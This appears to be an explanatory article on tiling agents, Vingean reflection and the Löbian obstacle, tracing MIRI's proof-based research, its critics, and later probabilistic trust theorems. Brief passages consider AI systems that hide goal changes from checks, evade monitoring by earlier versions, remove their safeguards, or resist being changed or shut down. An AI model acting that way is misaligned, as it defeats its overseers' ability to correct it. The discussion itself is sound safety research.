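# Tiling Agents and Vingean Reflection: Do They Apply to Machine-Learning Systems in 2026?

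## What are the tiling and Vingean reflection problems?

Tiling agents theory is the mathematical study of how an artificial agent could justifiably build or approve a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot foresee. A "successor" is any agent that another agent builds, trains or approves, including a later version of the original agent. Most of the theory dates from 2013 to 2016 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers studied idealized agents that take an action only after formally proving that it meets their goal. The AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks and work very differently, but they increasingly help to build and check the systems that replace them, so the question of how to justify approving a successor now has a practical relevance it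 lacked in 2013.

In *Tiling agents theory*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes agents whose successors closely resemble them, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor (hence the name). A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its successors or its later self. The hope was to find designs in which the good properties tile, above all the agent's goal and the care it takes in pursuing it.

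### Approving what one cannot predict

Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So to build a machine that played better than they did, the IBM engineers behind Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had to give up predicting its exact moves. As a chess program gets stronger, its builders can be surer that it will win, even as they become less sure of its next move. The example comes from *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A commenter on the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's code by hand, which is true given enough centuries, but the principle concerns agents without that much time.

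The Vingean principle is that an agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so its trust must rest on more abstract reasoning. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter successor, or about one's own future thinking, under that limit. It need not involve building anything. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know which move the extra minute will produce, because then there would be no point in taking it. But the player expects the extra thought to go towards winning. If it seemed likely to go towards losing, a sensible player would move at once.

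Standard models of rational choice leave out this problem. Before an ideal maximizer of expected utility (the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) chooses an action today, it works out its best choice in every situation that could arise tomorrow, so it has already done all its successor's reasoning. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gives this mismatch as a reason to look for other formal models. In the models that MIRI did study, the principle limits the form of the statements the parent may prove. The parent may prove statements about *all* the actions its successor might take, but may not single out the action the successor will take.

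A related idea is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, thinking as it now does, it would choose to go on thinking that way. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates this with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. It builds only successors that also maximize paperclips, because it expects any other kind to make fewer. Its goal is stable even though it is disastrous for everyone else, so if the builders got the goal wrong, stability would preserve the mistake.

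Stability also requires more than self-approval. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility clears some threshold. It is willing to build another satisficer, which makes it reflectively consistent. But it may be just as willing to build a maximizer, since it expects a maximizer's results to clear the threshold too. Its successor therefore may not choose the way it does.

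### The parent, the child and the missing step

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized these ideas in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They used agents that reason in formal logic, which already had tools for describing proofs.

A parent agent, A1, has a goal G and can build a child agent, A0, with the same goal. Both agents reason in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ in T". A0 takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b achieves G. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which counts as harmless in this construction.

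A1 can read A0's source code, and from the code it can prove this:

- For every action b, if A0 takes b, then □(b achieves G).

Before building A0, though, A1 needs something slightly different:

- For every action b, if A0 takes b, then b achieves G.

The second statement is the first with the box removed. To get from the first to the second, A1 must infer "the action works" from "A0 proved that it works". This inference seems safe, because A1 uses the same axioms as A0 and acts on its own proofs.

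Under the Vingean principle, A1 has to decide before A0 has found any proofs, and about actions that A1 cannot name. A1 therefore cannot avoid the problem by checking A0's proof line by line and reaching the conclusion for itself. It needs the general principle □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ is true", for every statement φ of the relevant kind.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent theory T at least as strong as Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this principle in general. Löb's theorem holds that if T proves □φ → φ (if φ is provable in T, then φ is true), then T already proves φ.

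A standard self-reference construction gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose that T also proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. T can prove that this line is itself provable, and provability carries over implications, so T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, since whatever is provable is provably so.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □L → □φ.
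5. The supposition turns this into □L → φ.
6. But line 5 is just what L asserts, so T proves L, and hence also □L.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give φ.

Substituting "0 = 1" for φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If T includes □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, T proves every statement, including false ones. An agent using such a theory could prove that any action achieves G. A proof-based agent therefore cannot place general trust in a successor that reasons from the same axioms, a problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle.

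In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) restated the problem for a more realistic agent. A clever but untrusted suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a safe default. A simple verifier checks the proof and uses the default if the proof fails. When such an agent considers rewriting itself into a near-copy, it fails at the same step. Adding the step as an axiom lets the agent prove the absurd conclusion that its new default is the worst possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares found that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the rewrite is better, faces the same obstacle.

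The same problem arises outside arithmetic. The derivation uses the self-referential sentence and three properties of the box: T can prove that its theorems are provable, the conclusion of an implication is provable if the implication and its premise are, and whatever is provable is provably provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy, game theory and computer science give their "knows" and "believes" operators the same properties, and become inconsistent once an agent can form such sentences about itself. The paper proposes two weaker logics that block the derivation. The result does not automatically extend to an agent whose beliefs come in degrees, because its "believes" need not have these properties.

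The Löbian obstacle differs from the more familiar limit that no program can decide everything about other programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of the familiar kind in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider a gate, meaning any procedure that always halts and accepts or rejects a proposed update, and construct an update that consults the gate, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. No gate can therefore accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The theorem does not rule out a gate that accepts only genuine improvements but misses some of them. The Löbian obstacle applies even to an agent that is willing to reject every doubtful successor and needs only to approve a copy of itself.

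### A chain that runs out

The obvious workaround is to have each child reason in a weaker theory than its parent. Suppose T0 is the standard axioms of set theory, T1 is T0 plus the axioms "if T0 proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, T2 adds the same axioms for T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can then trust a child that uses T6. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because neither theory is used to prove its own soundness.

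Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that starts at T7 can justify only seven rewrites before it reaches T0, because each rewrite lowers the level by one. Starting at a higher level only delays this. Even an infinite starting level doesn't prevent it, because every descending sequence of such levels (the ordinals) ends after finitely many steps. Each new agent can also prove less mathematics than its parent, which is a poor result for agents meant to improve themselves. For example, in the "hydra game" a player cuts heads off a tree that grows new ones. Peano Arithmetic can prove, for each height separately, that every strategy eventually kills hydras of that height, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once, while the theory one level up can.

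Too much trust in a later self's reasoning also causes failure, as the procrastination paradox shows. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that waiting is fine because its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot complete this argument because it cannot trust its later self's proofs, so it presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that a good solution to the obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

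### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein found a workaround that keeps the same theory from one generation to the next, and it became one of the two main technical results of the 2013 paper. It uses a toy game from Fallenstein's first post on the idea. In each round, an opponent shows the player a computer program, and the player can take the winnings, self-destruct, or double the stakes. If the player doubles, the program makes the next decision. It is then shown another program, which it can accept as its own successor by doubling the stakes again. A program is safe for n steps if no chain of up to n such acceptances, starting from it, ends in self-destruction.

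Now add a new symbol, κ (kappa), to the language of Peano Arithmetic. It stands for some whole number, and the theory contains no information about which. Call the new theory Tκ, and give it one extra family of axioms:

- If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

This weakens the forbidden principle so that a proof of φ implies only a slightly weaker version of φ, and only if κ is not zero.

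The discount is enough to make the theory sound, meaning that everything it proves is true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are trivially true. Now suppose that all theorems of Tκ are true when κ is some number n. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true when κ is n. Replacing κ with κ − 1 in φ gives a statement that means the same thing when κ is n + 1, so that statement is true and the new axioms hold for n + 1. By induction, they hold for every n. Löb's theorem causes no problem here because Tκ can't prove κ > 0, which is false when κ is 0, and so can't derive the unconditional □φ → φ from the new axioms.

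The agent accepts a program only if it finds a proof in Tκ that the program is safe for κ steps. It can reason about an exact copy of itself in Tκ. The copy accepts a program only if Tκ proves that program safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the new axiom implies that the program is safe for κ − 1 steps. Accepting the program takes one step, so the copy is safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent therefore has the proof it needs to accept its copy, and the copy will accept its own copy by the same argument, without moving to a weaker theory. An outside observer who knows that κ could be any number can conclude that the agent is safe for every finite number of steps.

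Fallenstein's first two proofs failed because the agent must reason about every program its child might accept, and the early axioms covered only statements about particular programs. The final version extends the axioms to formulas containing a variable.

The paper's other workaround is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next one's theorems are true, provided that a certain number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as set theory. However, an agent using this sequence falsely believes that the stronger theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein soon found a sequence whose theories prove only true statements, but each theory can show that the next one's theorems are true only for a restricted class of statements.

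### What the workarounds leave open

Neither device seems to describe how a reasonable agent would think. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean for an agent to believe in κ. In his reply, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver called the constructions clever but nonstandard and offered an alternative based on what an agent may rightly assert. He also observed that the problem is much easier if the second agent may only think and not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits.

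*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI summer workshop, describes more specific problems. Parametric polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but it covers only some of an agent's goals. It covers "nothing goes wrong for κ steps" but not "someone eventually presses the button", because the agent would have to know that κ is above zero before it could rely on a later self to press it. The agent also trusts a copy's future decisions but not the copy's present one, so if it sees a copy in the same position choose an action, it cannot save itself work by choosing the same one. Most of the designs also prevent an agent from relying on its own notes. If it proves a hard theorem, writes it down and finds the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem but not that the theorem is true.

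The 2013 paper left two larger problems open. Yudkowsky called them even more important and not even partially solved when he announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One is how an agent that weighs probabilities should approve changes to itself. The paper contains a crude extension to uncertain environments, but no basic rule for such approvals. A valid proof stays valid however many further facts come in, whereas a probability of 90% can drop to 10% with the next observation. A verifier can therefore accept a proof from a suggester it distrusts, but it cannot safely accept a probability estimate from that suggester, who can push the estimate up by mentioning only the favorable facts.

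The other problem is limited computation. A real agent cannot find the best possible successor, so it cannot follow the rule "build the best one." Satisficing is too weak because it accepts almost any successor that meets a minimum standard. Schmidhuber proposed switching to a new program whenever the switch is provably an improvement, but Yudkowsky judged this rule underspecified. The theory therefore lacked a rule that an agent with finite time and uncertain beliefs could use to approve successors.

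## Why did the early work use formal proofs, and why did it lose support?

MIRI's researchers knew that a real agent would have uncertain beliefs and limited time, but they started with proofs, mainly because small risks add up over many self-modifications. Yudkowsky gave this reason in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of the 2013 paper. He was considering an AI that might rewrite itself a billion times, and he wanted a design in which each rewrite did not add an independent chance of catastrophe.

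### How small risks compound

If each self-modification has an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 modifications is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If outside checks catch 90% of the failures, the risk per modification falls to 0.1% and the total over 100 modifications falls to about 10%, but over 1,000 modifications the total is again about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% over a billion modifications would require a risk of about one in 100 billion for each, and no realistic amount of testing could establish a rate that low.

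Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are true, every theorem proved from them is true, so the thousandth proof is as safe as the first. The risk comes from a false axiom, and it is present from the start. Yudkowsky thought that something like proof suited certain self-modifications, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals, because they happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

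The 63% figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If they aren't, the risk could be lower or higher. If a single inherited flaw would cause every failure, the risk over 100 steps may be little more than the risk at the first. The risk may also shrink with each step. A reader of the announcement pointed out that risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%, no matter how many steps there are. Another reader doubted that anyone could know in advance that the risks would fall so fast. On the other hand, a damaged agent may vet its successor badly, so that one failure makes the next more likely. The 10% figure also assumes that the checks work equally well at every step, even when the successor is smarter than whoever is checking it.

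Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested limiting the total risk without proofs by using martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. In the version Fallenstein worked out, the agent has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a catastrophe from which it never recovers, and it makes only those changes that leave its expected score at least as high as before. Since the score never exceeds 1, the expected score at any later time is at most the probability that the agent has avoided catastrophe until then. An agent that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, even though individual steps carry some risk.

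Fallenstein worried that this only restated the problem, and Yudkowsky asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can suggest methods, such as having an agent accept a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. Nobody in the discussion knew how to compute the score, but the argument shows that formal proof isn't the only conceivable way to stop risks from compounding.

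Yudkowsky called the 2013 model "very far off from how a realistic AI would work." He compared it to a description of perfect chess play with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from Deep Blue, but someone who can't give even that is confused about chess. When MIRI announced the 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, it also conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but it defended proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. In a document published by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, MIRI similarly said it used logic in its related work on uncertainty about logical statements because logic already had the tools for describing what programs do, which made it the simplest setting for toy models.

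### One model among many

The mathematician Jonah Sinick objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement that a toy model is useful only if it resembles the AI that people eventually build. He wrote that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights by studying which ones win games. In his view, MIRI had to show that its model was more than one of perhaps 10 billion equally likely candidates. He guessed that the first general AI would consist of many interacting specialized modules, with no mathematically defined goal, and thought safety researchers would do better to wait until it was clearer what the technology would look like. He argued that bridge builders had narrowed down a huge number of possible designs by experiment, because finding that a material is too weak rules out every design that uses it.

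Yudkowsky answered that ideas carry over from one design to another, and that if they didn't, sixty years of AI research would have been useless. A precise model also lets people identify its faults exactly. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but its definition helped critics state specific faults, such as that it might seize control of its reward signal.

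Steinhardt had a narrower complaint. He found most of MIRI's model reasonable but thought it separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since any learning program modifies itself all the time. This complaint applies to neural networks, because training changes their weights a little at every step and no agent approves each change. The model of a parent deciding whether to approve a child fits a company's decision to release or deploy a new system much better than it fits training.

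In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, made the most detailed case against MIRI's research program on "highly reliable agent designs", which included Vingean reflection. The program sought complete, principled descriptions of how an agent should reason and decide. Dewey knew of no such description that had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. He also noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the program, even among those who took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

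Dewey gave about a 20% chance that the program, if it matured and little other alignment research took place, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other methods to work, especially training systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. He still favored funding some of the work, partly because few others would.

Soares replied that MIRI did not expect advanced AI to need code that was bug-free or proved safe. He was concerned about early design choices that look minor but turn out to be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security holes.

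Much of the chance Dewey gave the program came from the possibility that advanced AI would look different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, so by his reasoning the chance should now be lower. Soares's point about early design choices still holds, but it supports basic research in general more than it supports a model in which agents act only on proofs.

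### Testing instead of proving

Some of the same people debated proofs and testing face to face in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, answer questions from Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky was willing to trust statistics when future cases come from the same source as the tests. After 1,000 successful draws from a well-mixed barrel, he would happily bet on the next draw. But he didn't think 10,000 successful runs in simulation justified the same confidence in the first run in the real world, where conditions differ. A superintelligent system would also operate under conditions that nobody could have tested. He doubted that statistical testing could make such a system even 90% likely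 to work.

Steinhardt thought this underestimated how robust any capable system has to be. He argued that an agent that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would also fail at ordinary tasks, so its builders would have to fix the problem for reasons unrelated to safety. Muehlhauser, arguing MIRI's side, wanted proof used alongside other methods. He gave the example of a robot bound for Mars, whose engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. He also conceded that the fastest route to general AI was probably a messy combination of machine-learning methods.

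Amodei asked whether a neural network for vision would already make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he would be content to include one if it only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried about a learned policy that controlled the system's changes to itself, so he wanted rigor mainly in that part. This is a more modest demand than proving everything safe, but it requires a system whose parts can be separated. In a language-model agent (a large language model that acts over many steps using tools), the same network interprets inputs and chooses actions, so there is no obvious boundary between the part that supplies beliefs and the part that would need rigor.

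Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the 2013 paper at MIRI's workshops, questioned whether the problem needed separate work. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano imagines an agent that shares its builders' values and estimates quantities as well as they do. The value of creating a particular successor is one of those quantities, so an agent that doesn't predictably misjudge them will weigh the successor correctly without a special principle of self-trust. He adds that people trust their own judgment because it has worked in the past, and that they drop a belief when they learn something that counts against it. On this view, researchers will either have to solve the problem to build human-level AI or be able to leave it to that AI once they have built it.

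Christiano also disputed the number of steps. Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency more than thirteenfold, which would make most earlier design work obsolete. He therefore thought that people should talk about "tens" of important changes rather than billions. Developers could check small changes in batches, losing less than a quarter of their speed, and earlier versions of the system could monitor later ones. The most dangerous kind of bug is also quite specific, since it has to change the system's goals while leaving its visible behavior almost intact.

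Having fewer steps lowers the total risk, but 30 changes with an independent 1% risk each still carry a total risk of about 26%. Checks that catch 90% of failures would reduce that to about 3%. The total risk therefore depends heavily on how well the checks work against a system that is hiding something. Christiano was more optimistic about this than MIRI. He expected that several supervisory systems would rarely fail at once, and that developers could make deception very hard to conceal.

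Defenders of MIRI's research argued that an AI specialized in mathematics and programming might become able to redesign itself before it could judge whether the new design would keep its goals. Christiano agreed that abilities would develop unevenly, but he thought an AI was unlikely to understand why a design was effective without also understanding why that design was motivated to do the right thing. His argument also assumes that the AI already shares its builders' values. If it doesn't, nobody has good reason to trust it to solve the problem.

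### Are proofs still impractical?

Steinhardt doubted in 2013 that an AI could feasibly prove its own modifications safe. The labor of writing long proofs is now a much weaker reason for doubt. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A small program can check a proof of any length, whoever wrote it, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines.

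In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes the same division of labor for programs that modify themselves. A proposer, which can be a language model, suggests a change and supplies a proof that the change respects a stated rule. A gate, ideally small and mechanical, checks the proof and rejects the change if the proof fails, so only the gate has to be trustworthy.

Amin's example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules can be changed. A change may add new behavior but must preserve what already worked. One proposed change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, gives 24. The gate accepts this change because existing expressions such as (+ 1 2) still give 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result because there is no proof that the change preserves the old behavior.

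The example works because Amin can write down exactly what a good change is. Mathematicians likewise agreed on exactly what the Riemann hypothesis meant for more than a century without a proof. No one has a comparable statement for "this trained network is a safe successor". The network's weights are numbers, and the claim that it produces a certain output from a certain input is exact. But a statement of safety would also have to define which outputs are acceptable in situations that nobody has listed, and how those outputs affect the world. The 2013 model avoided this difficulty by giving the agent a goal G already written in formal logic. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply a definition of safety, and if developers prove that a network meets a rough substitute, the proof guarantees only the substitute.

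Proofs look more promising for the ordinary software around a network. Developers might prove that a permission check never allows an agent to overwrite its own weights, whatever the agent outputs. Such a proof would limit what a successor could do, but it wouldn't show that the successor was good.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, since Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove regardless of effort. A permanent gate avoids the obstacle because people vouch for the gate, so the system never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. In Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated Public Reviews*, an outside reviewer of a MIRI paper made the related point that researchers who build proof-checking software already write automatic proof procedures, prove them sound once and then use them freely. The obstacle can return if the system may also replace its gate.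 Amin allows this only through another gate one level up, which resembles the series of ever stronger theories in the early tiling work. Amin lists the logic of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

### MIRI changes its priorities

The critics thought MIRI had chosen an unpromising model. MIRI gave other reasons for changing its priorities. In 2020 it cited slow progress, though on a different research program, and in 2024 it cited a lack of time.

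The program that disappointed MIRI in 2020 had begun in 2017 and was kept largely private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes it as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of cognition that people could easily see into, along with experiments on specific alignment problems. Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and announced that MIRI would scale the work back.

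This was not a judgment on tiling agents, which belonged to agent foundations, MIRI's public, theoretical line of research. MIRI had shifted much of its attention away from agent foundations in 2017 but continued it alongside the private program. In the same month, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* named two theoretical projects as the most interesting research MIRI had published that year: Scott Garrabrant's work on how to divide an agent from its environment, and a theory of decisions under deep uncertainty by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

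MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and Abram Demski, one of its researchers, left and looked for funding. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift towards policy and public outreach because MIRI thought technical work was very unlikely to solve alignment before AI became too dangerous. That judgment applies to nearly all technical alignment research, so it is weak evidence about whether the tiling approach in particular was sound.

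Work on tiling has continued on a small scale outside MIRI, and some of it still uses proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets a basic form of tiling by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* suggested setting the Löbian obstacle aside and studying powerful systems in which some top level of the learning algorithm never changes. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write that the proof-based framing "faced serious obstacles" because of Löb's theorem, so they study agents that maximize expected utility instead.

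## What has Demski proved by replacing proofs with probabilities?

Demski and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop such agents because Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, as AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

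A proof-based agent cannot use the general principle "if φ is provable, then φ is true". The probabilistic counterpart is "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true". If Löb's theorem also applied to this counterpart, a system that could prove the counterpart for some φ could also prove φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". A sensible system gives this sentence a probability of zero, and its information about its own probabilities can be accurate enough for it to prove that this one is below 90%. It can therefore prove "if this system gives '0 = 1' a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", since an "if" statement with a false condition is true. But it cannot prove that 0 = 1, so the theorem fails. A system that deals only in proofs can't make the corresponding argument, because proving that it never proves "0 = 1" would mean proving its own consistency.

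In a probabilistic system, the usual derivation of Löb's theorem breaks at the step from "L is provable" to "L is provably provable", because the system has only approximate access to its own probabilities. If it gives L a probability of at least 90%, it can be sure that the probability is at least 89%, or at least 89.99%, but not that it is at least 90%. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but the derivation needs it to be zero.

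Armstrong had removed an objection but had not proved a tiling theorem. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had shown that a system with this approximate self-knowledge could exist in principle. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky cautioned that this did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Someone still had to find a version that a computer could run, and to work out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

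Demski wrote in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also preferred to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and will keep them, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He thought it was a mistake to try to prove every action safe. When he wrote the post in late 2024, he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling earlier and was still pursuing it.

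### Trustors and trustees

Demski and colleagues define trust between two agents, each considered at the moment of a single decision. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the trustee. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. For example, an agent might not want to change its later self's goals but still want to give it more memory.

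The trustor and trustee can be one agent at two times or two different agents, which gives the theory four applications:

- AI to AI: will an AI keep its safety properties when it can change itself?
- Agent to agent: does a way of making decisions recommend its own replacement? If so, it is in a sense inconsistent, whoever uses it.
- Human to AI: if people built AI according to some proposal, would they have reason to wish they had built it differently?
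- AI to human: will an AI leave people free to make their own decisions, including the decision to change it or shut it down? Researchers call this property corrigibility.

Demski thinks the AI-to-AI question matters even if developers plan to prevent self-modification. If an AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, its developers are effectively its adversaries and can never safely give it that chance.

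### Updateless decision theory

An agent may want to change itself simply because it makes decisions badly. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. But once an ordinary agent has seen heads, it can only lose money by paying, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would become an agent that pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile.

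An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation, so it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in 2009, produced two versions. Both evaluate actions using the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything.

- UDT 1.0 considers one situation at a time. In situation o, the agent takes the action a with the highest E(u | I do a in o), its expected utility on the supposition that it does a there.
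- UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, where a policy lists an action for every situation the agent might observe. The agent adopts the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT, though LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling by the contributor Diffractor.

### Two theorems and a pair of buttons

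Theorem 1 states that, under an assumption called Policy Fairness, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Every such policy has a plain equivalent, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself but behaves as the modification would have made it behave. Policy Fairness means that the two policies have the same expected utility, so the theorem follows immediately. Under this assumption, the environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk in another direction, but not for running on one kind of chip instead of another. Some such assumption is necessary, because an environment could otherwise reward agents for rewriting themselves.

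However, a UDT 1.1 agent settles all its responses in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Real agents have to do new thinking in new situations, which is the case the Vingean principle is about.

A UDT 1.0 agent is more realistic in this respect, since it chooses its present action while unsure of its other choices. But that uncertainty can give it a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent knows the rules throughout. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

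Suppose that in the first round the agent is 90% sure it will press red in the second, whatever it does now. Pressing red now is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and pressing green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. If the agent can also press green and force its later self to do the same, that option is worth $10, so the agent modifies itself.

Making the agent more optimistic about its later self helps surprisingly little. An agent that is 90% sure its later self will press green values an ordinary press of green at $9, still less than $10. The motive disappears completely only if the agent is certain of the later press.

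Theorem 2 therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's actual action in that situation. This excludes traps like the button game. Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, the plain equivalent of its policy would be just as good overall, so the ordinary action in that policy would have to look at least as good as the self-modifying one, contradicting the strict preference.

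The proof is valid but explains little. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself only because the proof makes a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

### Trusting a choice one cannot foresee

For Theorem 3, Demski and colleagues replaced that assumption with several smaller ones that make the agent reason about how it decides. They also added a restriction called Limited Self-Modification, under which a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and the new response cannot be another self-modification.

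Suppose the agent is considering an action m that would force a response r in some other situation. The proof compares m with the agent's ordinary actions:

1. Fine-Grained Fairness: m is worth the same as merely pretending to do m, on the supposition that the agent would have given response r anyway.
2. That pair of choices is worth no more than the best possible pair, by the definition of "best".
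3. Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much as the best pair is worth if it takes its best ordinary action now and supposes only that its other response will be *whichever one belongs to the best pair*. It need not know which response that is.
4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response belonging to the best pair is also the one that looks best when considered alone.
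5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that in the other situation it will give whichever response looks best when considered alone. The supposition in line 3 therefore adds nothing to what it already believes, and the agent can drop it.

The agent's best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as m, so the agent has no reason to prefer m. Unlike Theorem 1, this argument satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent knows how its other self will choose but not what it will choose.

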